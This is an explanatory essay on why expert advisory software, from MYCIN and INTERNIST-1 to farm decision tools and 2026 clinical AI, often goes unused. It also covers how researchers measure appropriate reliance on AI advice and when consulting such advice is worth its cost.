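# Why expert advisory software often goes unused, and what that implies for calibrated reliance on AI

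## What advisory software is and how much of it went unused

Advisory software is any program that recommends or informs a decision that a person still makes. A farmer may use it to choose a fertiliser rate, a doctor to choose a drug, a judge to decide on bail, or a manager to plan stock. The term covers the decision support systems that researchers and companies have built since the 1970s. It also covers expert systems, which apply rules or knowledge from specialists, and the AI systems that people now consult in ordinary language. It excludes software that acts without a person's decision.

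Yield Prophet, a program for Australian grain growers, is typical of advisory software for farms. Growers in dry regions depend on rain and on water already stored in the soil, and they have to commit money to the crop before they know how the season will turn out. Yield Prophet runs a scientific model of crop growth so that a grower or farm consultant can try out different choices and compare the results. According to *The Cumulative Tradition of Decision Support Systems Research* (Ingram, 2022), scientists wanted to offer simple "what if" scenarios and leave the decision to the grower.

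MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University began in 1972, advised doctors on severe infections of the blood and of the membranes around the brain. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules. Some rules linked a bacterium's appearance under the microscope and the conditions in which it grew to its probable identity, with a number for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards through the rules from its goal, a choice of treatment, to find which facts it still needed. The doctor entered those facts at a terminal, mostly as one-word answers, and then received a list of likely organisms and a recommended prescription.

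### Three steps between the software and the decision

Advice from a program like these can fail to reach a decision at three different points.

Adoption is the choice to make a tool available or to use it regularly. Organisations and individuals can choose differently. For example, doctors may never open a program their hospital bought, and an employee may use software that the employer didn't provide. Consultation is asking for or reading the tool's advice in a particular case. Reliance is letting that advice determine the decision.

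Because the rates at which software is installed, opened and followed multiply, widely installed software can still affect few decisions. Suppose that half the clinics in a region install a diagnostic program, that their doctors open it in a tenth of the cases where it could help, and that they follow its advice half the time. A survey of clinics would put adoption at 50%, but doctors would follow the program's advice in only 2.5% of the cases where it could help. If they followed every recommendation they saw, that share would rise only to 5%.

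Some software gives advice without being asked. For example, a warning may appear while a doctor is writing a prescription, and its effect depends on whether the doctor reads it and then acts on it or overrides it. A low share of accepted recommendations is not a fault in itself, because a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation has used the program well. Adoption and consultation are fairly easy to count, but reliance is harder to judge because somebody has to know whether the advice was right.

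### The record on farms

In *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers*, McCown and colleagues (2002) recalled that for much of the previous 25 years it had seemed only a matter of time before decision support systems became standard tools on family farms. By 2002 most farmers in industrialised countries owned and used computers, including 75% of Australian grain growers according to one figure from around that time, and they could choose from hundreds of affordable packages. Use of the packages had still not grown with computer ownership, so a shortage of computers, which might have explained non-use in 1980, could no longer explain it.

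In *Decision support tools for agriculture*, Rose, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) first listed every tool they could find that might contribute to a farming decision in the United Kingdom. They found 395, using the research literature, web and app-store searches, and lists from agricultural experts. They counted software, phone apps, text alerts, online calculators and printed guidance, and excluded only human advice.

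The team then interviewed 244 farmers face to face in seven areas of England and Wales, and held longer interviews with 33 professional advisers, including agronomists and livestock consultants. Together they named 73 tools that they used, less than a fifth of the number on the list. Among the farmers, 49% used some kind of tool, including paper ones, to inform their decisions. Software was the most useful form for 28%, paper for 22% and apps for 10%. All 33 advisers regularly used some form of decision support, but they tended to keep to a few common tools.

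The figure of 73 is probably an undercount, because Rose and colleagues asked farmers to name only the tools they found most useful, up to three. A specialised program with a few dozen users in another county would not have shown up. But the sample may also make use look more common than it was. About half the farmers originally sampled opted out or never came to the phone, and fewer than a third of the rest took part. Those who agreed to talk about how they make decisions may well have been keener than most. The 395 tools also competed with one another, and Rose and colleagues did not argue that a farmer should use many of them. A tool that nobody named may have lost out to a better one. None of this does much to change the other finding, that half the farmers used nothing, not even a printed factsheet.

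In the team's statistical model, the odds of using any tool fell by about 4% with each year of a farmer's age, so a farmer ten years older than another had odds more than a third lower. Larger farms used tools more. One upland farmer with two hundred ewes thought a tool was not worth the bother, but might have considered one for two thousand. Lowland grazing farms and dairy farms used tools less than cereal farms, though interviewees described dairying as rich in data and well suited to software.

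Farmers' reliance on advisers also complicates the count. Several advisers said their clients did not see running such tools as a farmer's job and left technical decisions to the advisers. Some farmers who used no tool themselves will therefore have acted on a tool's output through their adviser.

Adoption figures can also make a tool look more successful than it is. Many of the farmers and advisers whom Rose and colleagues interviewed used the same program for planning fertiliser applications, and they complained about it freely. One adviser called it a beast and had not met many people who got on with it. Another sometimes wanted to throw it out of the window, but kept it because having it made an inspection easier. A survey would count both as users, but that count would not show whether the program's recommendations changed how much fertiliser anyone spread.

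Farmers took up programs that did a recurring job, or helped them satisfy an inspector, more readily than programs meant to improve their judgement. A livestock consultant praised a rationing program, which helps to work out feed for animals, because the science behind it was sound: "I think we trust the answers fairly well." Farmers also buy general-purpose programs such as accounting packages, as any other business does, and the list of 395 did not fully capture these.

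Scientists in Australia expected farmers to use crop simulations to run a forecast for each field and each season. Farmers instead treated the programs as a kind of game in which they could test their rules of thumb, and some stopped once they had learnt the principles. For those farmers, a fall in use was a sign that the software had worked. It is hard to establish how many there were, because Ingram draws on published project histories and conversations with researchers, and a usage log would look the same whether a farmer had learnt the principles or lost patience. Ingram still concludes from the literature overall that there is little evidence of uptake or sustained use, in agriculture or in other industries.

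### MYCIN: good advice that no hospital used

The quality of the neglected advice is often unclear on farms, but MYCIN's was measured directly. An early evaluation had given encouraging results, but the judges had known which advice came from the program, and the specialists had disagreed with one another about the best treatment. The Stanford group therefore ran a blinded test. MYCIN and eight people prescribed treatment for the same ten cases. The eight were five members of the Stanford medical faculty, a senior resident, a postdoctoral researcher and a student. Eight outside specialists then assessed the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer program.

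The judges approved 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, according to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study* of the test. The faculty members scored between roughly 40% and 60%, the postdoctoral researcher 60%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. Eight judges each assessed ten cases, giving 80 verdicts per prescriber, so MYCIN's lead over the best specialists was only a few verdicts. This suggests that the program was about as good as specialists on cases of this kind. The judges still rejected about a third of MYCIN's prescriptions, which reflects how much the specialists differed among themselves.

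No hospital used MYCIN in routine care. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*, a later review, attributes this to the time it took to enter a patient's data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical worries. On this account, the quality of MYCIN's advice hardly mattered, because doctors on the wards never had the chance to weigh it. The developers drew a similar lesson and extensively revised the design for their next program, ONCOCIN, to get past the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of the clinic.

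MYCIN did influence work outside hospitals. Its developers published their methods and released EMYCIN, a version of the software without the medical knowledge, to which others could add their own rules. In a commentary on MYCIN, Wyatt credits this with prompting widespread experiments with expert systems in universities and companies in the early 1980s, and with helping to start a thriving commercial sector.

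### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1 was a more ambitious program, developed at the University of Pittsburgh to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine, even in patients who had several at once. Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, recounts its development in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (2010). The medical knowledge came from the work of Jack Myers, a former head of medicine at Pittsburgh to whom other doctors brought their hardest cases. The computer scientist Harry Pople provided the first reasoning methods.

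For each disease, the team read between 50 and 250 journal articles and compiled a profile of the findings that doctors had reliably reported in patients, with an average of 85 findings per profile. They gave each finding two scores, one from 0 to 5 for how strongly it pointed to the disease and one from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had it. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis, for example, scored 0 and 4, because most patients have it but so many other illnesses cause fever that it gives no reason to suspect this one. Each profile took two to four weeks of full-time work, and by 2010 the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years.

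The program performed impressively on difficult published cases in a 1982 evaluation, but it was hard to use. A doctor had to translate the patient's history into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type them in, and wait while the program worked through the case. One analysis took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor also needed an account on a computer facility at Stanford, which only people with a federal research grant could get.

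The developers came to think they had misjudged the user. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that the early builders of such programs, themselves included, had been too ambitious about what the computer should do, and that this had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor hands over the facts of the case and waits for a verdict, and the doctor's own knowledge plays no part in reaching it. But few clinicians, as Miller later put it, lost all their diagnostic abilities when faced with a difficult case. They needed help with part of the problem, which INTERNIST-1 could not give without taking over the rest.

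Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, was an attempt to fix this. It used the same knowledge base on an ordinary personal computer and gave answers in seconds or minutes. Doctors could look up the most common findings of a disease, or check a suspected diagnosis against a case to see which findings it didn't explain. They could also enter a few findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For example, fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart at the top. Doctors could still run a full consultation in the old style.

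A company formed by one of the developers began to sell QMR in 1990, and a Hearst Corporation subsidiary soon bought the business. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 the program was no longer on the market. Miller hypothesizes that the buyers had too little training. At medical conferences, the team had found that even highly capable doctors could not and would not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture. Those who became long-term users had worked through problems of their own with an experienced user beside them.

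QMR is a fair test of the "Greek Oracle" diagnosis, and the result is mixed. The new design removed most of the waiting and put the doctor in charge, but the product still failed commercially. Training may be the reason. Or doctors may have seldom had a case where the program was useful enough to justify spending even a few minutes on it, which would fit Miller's own remark about how much they could do unaided. The developers had spent decades on the knowledge base and were unlikely to doubt its value. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

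Miller also complained, in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994), that articles on diagnostic software tended to open with the disclaimer that after years of research and millions of dollars "none is in widespread use". The disclaimer was true of any single system but misleading about the field, because diagnostic programs, many of them simple, were ubiquitous by then. A familiar example is the electrocardiograph that prints a suggested reading beside the heartbeat trace. It needs no typing and does one narrow job, and few of the people who use it would think of it as an expert system. The large consultation programs, which attracted the attention, were the ones that went unused.

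### Use of AI at work and in medicine in 2026

Doctors now consult software on a much larger scale than they consulted QMR. *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an October 2026 report from Harvard Medical School, covers 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States who had used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that time the clinicians submitted 270 million queries, about 280 each. Just over half the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

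Surveys also show physicians using AI more. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, from the start of the year, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81% adds those who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November more than half of physicians told Doximity, an online network for doctors, that they used AI daily, although many also worried about its accuracy.

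Doctors use AI mostly as a quick reference, which was QMR's most modest function, and much less for diagnosis. This supports part of what the QMR team came to believe. Current systems also accept questions in plain English, so doctors no longer have to translate a case into terms from a fixed list of 5,000.

Use is much patchier elsewhere. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking page. The daily share was 44% in technology companies. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults that summer, found that 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month.

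Much of this activity does not involve advice on decisions. Gallup found that among employees who use AI, 51% use it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 39% for general assistance or problem-solving. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing than before, while most notice no change in mental effort. Someone who has AI polish an email has not taken advice on a decision, so the share of workers who consult AI for advice must be lower than the share who use it.

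As on farms, having the tool does not guarantee its use. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* analysed a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees from February 2026. In organisations that made AI available, 67% of leaders used it at least a few times a week, against 46% of staff without management duties. Of those who never used it, 46% preferred to go on working as they did, 43% had ethical objections, 43% worried about privacy and security, and 39% did not believe that AI could help with their work. British farmers had given some of the same answers about habit and relevance ten years earlier. These are the reasons people state, and a preference for the old way of working may rest on a reasonable judgement that the new way would not be worthwhile.

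The 2026 figures all measure adoption and consultation, not how far people let the answers determine what they do or whether they are right to. This gap matters more as use grows, particularly because clinicians often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty, where they are less able to spot a mistake. Anupam Jena, the Harvard study's corresponding author, said that information on how doctors' use of AI affects patients is still limited.

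Researchers have usually explained unused advisory software in one of four ways: the program explained its advice poorly, it fitted badly into the working day, payment and liability gave people little reason to follow it, or there was no intermediary to consult the software and pass its advice to the person deciding. Two rival explanations are that the advice may not have been worth the effort of getting it, and that people may weigh advice badly even when it is good and in front of them.

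## How reliance on advice is measured

To judge whether someone was right to follow advice, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it, what the advice was, and what the correct answer was. Usage logs and surveys rarely contain all three, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which the correct answer is known and participants record their own answer before they see the advice.

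### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The vocabulary for reliance comes from research on automation in places such as cockpits and factories. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

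Researchers who study AI advice have since narrowed these terms. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) equates misuse, or overreliance, with accepting incorrect advice, and disuse, or underreliance, with rejecting correct advice. Because people can only reject advice they have seen, the narrower meaning of disuse leaves out much of the non-use on farms and in hospitals, such as when a farmer neglects a program by never opening it.

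Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. In a definition that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) quote in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Calibrated reliance is more demanding, because it means following advice more where it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement, and less where it is not. Someone could have an accurate idea of how good a tool is overall and still follow it in the wrong cases. (Whether a tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy is a separate matter.)

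People can also rely on a system they don't trust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who has had a bad experience with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and therefore distrusts it. The judge may still base a sentence on its output, for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

Questionnaires about trust are a weak substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers about trusting and relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

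### Judgement, advice, second judgement

In the standard experiment, a participant makes a judgement, sees the advice, and then keeps or revises the judgement. Psychologists devised this arrangement, known as the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied it to language models. Its 400 participants tried logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images, first on their own and then with a model's advice.

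If the answer is a number, researchers can calculate how far the participant moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a grower expects 2 tonnes of wheat per hectare, a program forecasts 3, and the grower settles on 2.4. The weight of advice is the change in the grower's estimate (0.4) divided by the gap between the forecast and the first estimate (1), or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the grower ignored the forecast, and 1 means the grower adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the gap is zero. It measures how much people rely on advice, not whether they should, since it would be 0.4 whether the field yielded 2 tonnes per hectare or 3.

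For questions with right and wrong answers, the answer at each of the three stages can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. An example shows why researchers need all eight. Suppose a user and a tool each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are right in 740 cases, only the user is right in 60, only the tool is right in 160, and neither is right in 40. Alone, the user gets 800 right and the tool gets 900. They disagree only in the 220 cases where one is right and the other is wrong, because when both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer.

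The user now sees the tool's advice and keeps their first answer when the advice agrees with it. When it disagrees, the user accepts 80% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. The table compares this discerning user with someone who gives the same first answers and switches just as often, but at random.

| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | What happened | Discerning user | Random switcher |
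|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | Right | Advice confirmed a correct answer | 740 | 740 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | User abandoned a shared correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | User rejected wrong advice | 42 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 18 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | User accepted correct advice | 128 | 106 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 32 | 54 |
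| Wrong | Wrong | Right | User corrected a shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Advice confirmed an error | 40 | 40 |
| | | | **Final answers right** | **910** | **866** |

Both users switch in 146 of the 220 disagreements, or 66%, and override the tool in the other 74. The discerning user gets 910 answers right, more than either the user or the tool gets alone. The random switcher gets about 866 right, fewer than they would have by copying the tool every time. A hospital that recorded only how often its doctors overrode a program could not tell these two kinds of user apart.

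The same ambiguity affects any count of how often people follow advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider ten yes-or-no recommendations, of which seven are right. Someone who follows seven of the ten could get all ten answers right or only four, depending on which seven they followed.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that distinguish the two people in the example. Relative AI reliance is how often the person changed to the right answer when they were at first wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept the right answer when they were at first right and the tool was wrong. The discerning user scores 80% (128 of 160) on the first and 70% (42 of 60) on the second, while the random switcher scores 66% and 34%.

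The two rates should be read together, because a user who rejects nearly all advice will have a high rate of self-reliance even without noticing any errors. For anyone who switches at random, the two rates add up to about 100%, however often that person switches.

This affects how to read the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the rates. In it, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, first alone and then with a program's prediction, and earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed payment. Among those who saw the prediction without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means that participants gave way to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their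 minds and hardly able to tell good advice from bad, although the team took the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

The experiment also shows that a trust questionnaire can miss differences in reliance. A second group, which also saw explanations, accepted correct advice 39% of the time, but average trust in the program was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

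Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the tool agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgement. An older method counts them. In the example, the discerning user finishes with the wrong answer in 58 of the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, so the older method gives an overreliance rate of 58%. In 40 of those cases the user had already made the same mistake, so the advice misled the user in only 18.

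*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older approach, ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two looked at whether the tool's influence was beneficial or harmful. Rates that different experiments report as "overreliance" may therefore not be comparable.

A single score for appropriate reliance can be harder still to interpret. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), pooled six diagnostic experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. They counted a case as appropriate reliance if the clinician rightly accepted or rejected the advice, or reached the right answer after both the clinician and the advice had been wrong. They also gave credit when agreement on a correct diagnosis raised the clinician's confidence, or agreement on a wrong one lowered it. They divided the total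 credit by the number of all cases. The pooled score was 28%, and they suggest treating anything below 30% as poor.

But the advice contradicted the clinicians' first opinion in only 27% of cases, so resolving every disagreement correctly would have added only 27 percentage points to the score. The rest had to come mostly from changes in confidence, and a radiologist who was already certain of a correct diagnosis could not become more certain. A low score is therefore weak evidence that clinicians handled the advice badly.

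### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

All these rates depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the user couldn't have known for certain when deciding. If a tool is right in 95% of cases of a certain kind, a doctor who follows it against a weak hunch has decided well, even when the tool turns out to be wrong. Counting that case as overreliance penalises the doctor for bad luck.

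Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the advice more. Yet when researchers count the individual mistakes in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less.

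Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the tool's answer when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and chooses the answer with the better expected result. A person overrelies if they choose the tool's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and underrelies if they choose it less often.

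The next step is to work out how many correct answers each kind of mistake loses. In the 1,000 cases, someone who had to either always follow the tool or always ignore it would do better to follow it, and the 900 correct answers they would get are the baseline. If the cases contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker gets 960 right, missing only the 40 that both the tool and the user get wrong. This difference of 60 is the most that the user's own judgement could add to the tool.

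The discerning user gets 910, capturing 10 of those 60. To explain the other 50, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who must accept the tool's answer 146 times, as the user did, but does so only where it is right. This person would get 946. The shortfall of 14 from the full 960 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too rarely. The remaining 36 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The random switcher has the same reliance loss but a discrimination loss of about 80, more than the user's judgement could have added.

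The right remedy depends on the type of loss. Telling users how accurate a tool is may help if they follow it too much or too little overall. It may help less if they accept about the right amount of advice but in the wrong cases. Those users need help recognising when the tool is likely to fail. The 1,000-case example counts every error equally, but the framework can also weight errors by how serious they are, so that a missed cancer counts more than an unnecessary scan.

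Guo and colleagues tested the approach by reanalysing published experiments. In one, participants answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI that the researchers had made about as accurate as the participants. The original team suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI.

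The benchmark depends on how much information the cases contain, which is difficult to establish. If nothing in the 1,000 cases indicated when the tool was wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow it every time and get 900 right, and the discerning user could reach 910 only by luck. Guo and colleagues mainly used a generous estimate that treats the details of each case as if they revealed the right answer. This probably overstates the discrimination loss, because it includes some errors that nobody could have avoided. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

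Under their definition, behavior described as underreliance can also count as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues described the 30% acceptance of correct advice in their own hotel-review experiment as severe underreliance. The program was 86% accurate in general, but they had chosen the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants who received advice without explanations were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore the program, and these participants, who could barely tell, arguably followed it too much. Their accuracy after seeing the advice was slightly lower, at 53.9%, although the difference could be due to chance.

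### What laboratory measures miss

The reviews in that experiment contained far more bad advice than the program would normally give. Researchers often need to do this because they cannot study how people respond to errors that hardly ever occur, but the rates they measure then describe how people behave with a much worse tool.

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined 56 studies in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* and concluded that researchers have largely neglected to reproduce realistic decisions. In 20 of the 22 experiments in a smaller review by Raees and Papangelis, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In 45%, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. People paid a few cents to spot a fake review have much less at stake than when a farmer's income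 or a patient's health depends on the decision, and they may not bother to check advice that they would examine closely at work.

The three-stage design can change behaviour. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, many people at work see a recommendation before they have formed a view, and asking for a first answer may make participants cling to it. In one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who judged first had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the advice immediately, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that showing advice later and only in some cases reduced overreliance, but users also disregarded correct advice more often. Rates from the three-stage design may therefore not apply to software that shows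 its recommendation immediately, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer.

Accepting or rejecting an answer is also a small part of many jobs. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues drew on their work with clinicians to argue that the usual measures of reliance can miss both the uses and the failures of medical AI. A doctor may follow only part of a treatment recommendation. An incorrect diagnosis may prompt a further test that helps the patient, although an experiment would record only that the advice was misleading. Conversely, clinicians may take a recommendation seriously in a study but find it useless on the ward because it appears after they have entered the order. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measures of reliance but use them in tasks closer to clinical work. Their position paper doesn't estimate how often these problems distort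 results.

The largest omission is whether people consult the tool at all. Guo and colleagues have to assume that the person always looks at the recommendation, and the standard experiment ensures this by putting the advice on the screen. Participants do not have to remember that the tool exists, decide to use it for a case, or type in a patient's findings as users of INTERNIST-1 did. They may be weighing advice they would never have asked for. In the 1,000-case example, the tool raised the discerning user's score by 110 because the user saw its advice every time. If the user had consulted it in only a tenth of the cases, chosen at random, the gain would have been about 11. A user who could tell which cases were difficult might keep much more of the benefit by asking only about those.

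## When the advice is not worth the cost of asking

Asking a tool for advice takes time and effort, and the effort pays off only if it changes a decision for the better. When the tool recommends what the person was about to do anyway, they gain nothing except perhaps some reassurance. Consultation is therefore worthwhile only if the expected gain from changed decisions exceeds its cost:

(chance of correcting a mistake × value of correcting it) − (chance of introducing a mistake × cost of that mistake) > cost of consulting

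In the 1,000-case example, the discerning user made 110 more correct decisions with advice than without it. If a correct decision is worth $50 more than a wrong one, the advice is worth $5,500, or $5.50 a case. But if each consultation takes five minutes and the user earns $90 an hour, the time costs $7.50 a case. The user would lose an average of $2 per consultation, even though the tool is more accurate than they are and they handle its advice well. They would break even if each consultation took 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

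The user could do better by asking less often. Suppose they can pick out 300 doubtful cases that account for 90 of the 110 gains. Consulting the tool only on those cases costs $2,250 and brings in $4,500. Someone who rarely opens a good program may therefore be using it sensibly. But people have to decide whether to ask before they know what the advice will be, and they usually have a much clearer idea of the time it will take than of the mistakes it will prevent.

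### Decisions where precision adds little

Many farm software programs calculate the best amount of an input, such as fertiliser. Suppose a grower's profit in dollars per hectare is 400 + 4x − 0.02x², where x is the dose in kilograms. Profit is highest at a dose of 100 kilograms.

| Dose (kg per hectare) | Profit ($ per hectare) | Loss compared with the best dose |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 400 | 33.3% |
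| 50 | 550 | 8.3% |
| 80 | 592 | 1.3% |
| 90 | 598 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 600 | 0 |
| 120 | 592 | 1.3% |

A grower who misses the best dose by 20% loses only 1.3% of the profit. Economists call this a flat payoff function, because the curve is almost level around its peak. The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error removes three-quarters of the loss, and each further improvement in the advice gains less. Even a perfect program would be worth only $8 per hectare to this grower, or $80 on ten hectares and $8,000 on a thousand. The work of learning the program may be much the same on either farm, which could help explain why larger British farms used more tools.

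Flat payoffs are common in practice. *Thinking like an economist 24*, a post by the Australian agricultural economist David Pannell, gives the example of spreading lime on acidic soil in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes gave a return within 5% of the maximum. The 2.7 figure was itself uncertain because it rested on imperfect measurements and some guesswork. When another researcher showed agronomists similarly flat payoff curves for fertiliser in the 1970s, he met "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror".

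In *Flat Earth Economics*, Pannell (2006) concluded that information for refining a decision is often worth little, and that farmers often have room to consider things the calculation leaves out, such as risk or cash flow. Babcock and Pautsch modelled one such refinement, matching the fertiliser rate to each type of soil in a field, and estimated that farmers in 12 Iowa counties would gain between $1.52 and $7.43 an acre, before the cost of the technology.

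But payoffs are not flat everywhere. Farquharson's *Production response and input demand in decision making* used a crop simulation with 90 years of weather records to estimate what nitrogen was worth to wheat growers near Gunnedah in New South Wales. With moderate soil moisture and 75 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare already in the soil, an extra kilogram cost $1 and brought in $2.50 in a very poor season, $4.60 in an average one and $7.10 in a very good one.

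Farquharson acknowledges that his profit curves are still flat near the top. The high returns go to growers who are well short of the best rate. Likewise, in the worked example, an extra kilogram adds about $3.20 to profit at a dose of 20 but only about 40 cents at a dose of 90. Advice is therefore valuable to a grower who is far from the best dose but almost worthless to one who is already close. Developers who estimate a program's value by comparing its recommendations with no fertiliser, or with very poor practice, will overestimate its value to a competent farmer.

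A flat curve for a whole field can also hide patches of soil where the dose matters much more, and it leaves out costs to other people. If each kilogram of fertiliser in the example did $1 of damage to nearby rivers, the best dose for everyone together would be 75. A grower who applied 100 would lose nothing personally and have no financial reason to consult a program that recommended 75.

### EPIPRE and the farmers who had learned enough

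EPIPRE was a Dutch program that advised wheat growers on when to spray against pests and diseases. Growers normally sprayed one to four times a season. Members inspected each field in a standard way and sent their observations by post to a computer centre, which posted back advice for that field. *Computergesteunde voorlichting* (Blokker, 1984) reports a study of the program for the Dutch agriculture ministry, done when some 500 to 600 farmers were taking part. The research team interviewed 357 farmers in early 1982: 156 users, 76 who had left and 125 who had never joined.

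Only 17.5% of users said they had always followed EPIPRE's advice strictly. At least once, 46.5% had sprayed more often than advised, 41.3% had sprayed before the advice arrived, and 32.3% had used more pesticide in a treatment than recommended. About half complained about waiting two or three days for an answer, and about half thought the program recommended too few treatments.

Farmers do not seem to have lost money by departing from the advice. Blokker found no statistically significant effect of EPIPRE on net yield (crop earnings after costs). Farmers who followed the program strictly tended to spray less often and with less pesticide. This mostly lowered their yields, but they saved enough on spraying to make up for it, so the amount they sprayed made little financial difference, as on a flat payoff curve. Because farmers chose whether to join, differences between the groups could have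 hidden a real benefit, and using less pesticide may have helped the environment. But growers who joined to earn more got little financial return for the hours they spent inspecting wheat.

About a quarter of the ex-users had left because it took too long to make the observations properly, and about half because they felt they had learned enough. Between 75% and 90% of users and ex-users said that EPIPRE had taught them to inspect their fields closer to the right time, to recognise pests and diseases, and to judge when to spray, but nobody tested their skill. The government's farm advisers had also shown growers how to decide using far fewer measurements than EPIPRE needed. A farmer who had learned to recognise the diseases and knew this simpler method had little reason to go on posting observations.

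The ministry continued EPIPRE after 1982, partly because of what farmers had learned from it. But if a program is useful mainly for what it teaches, each consultation is worth less as the user learns, while the effort stays the same. We should then expect many users to drop out even if the program works. The Australian growers, for example, stopped running crop simulations once they understood the principles.

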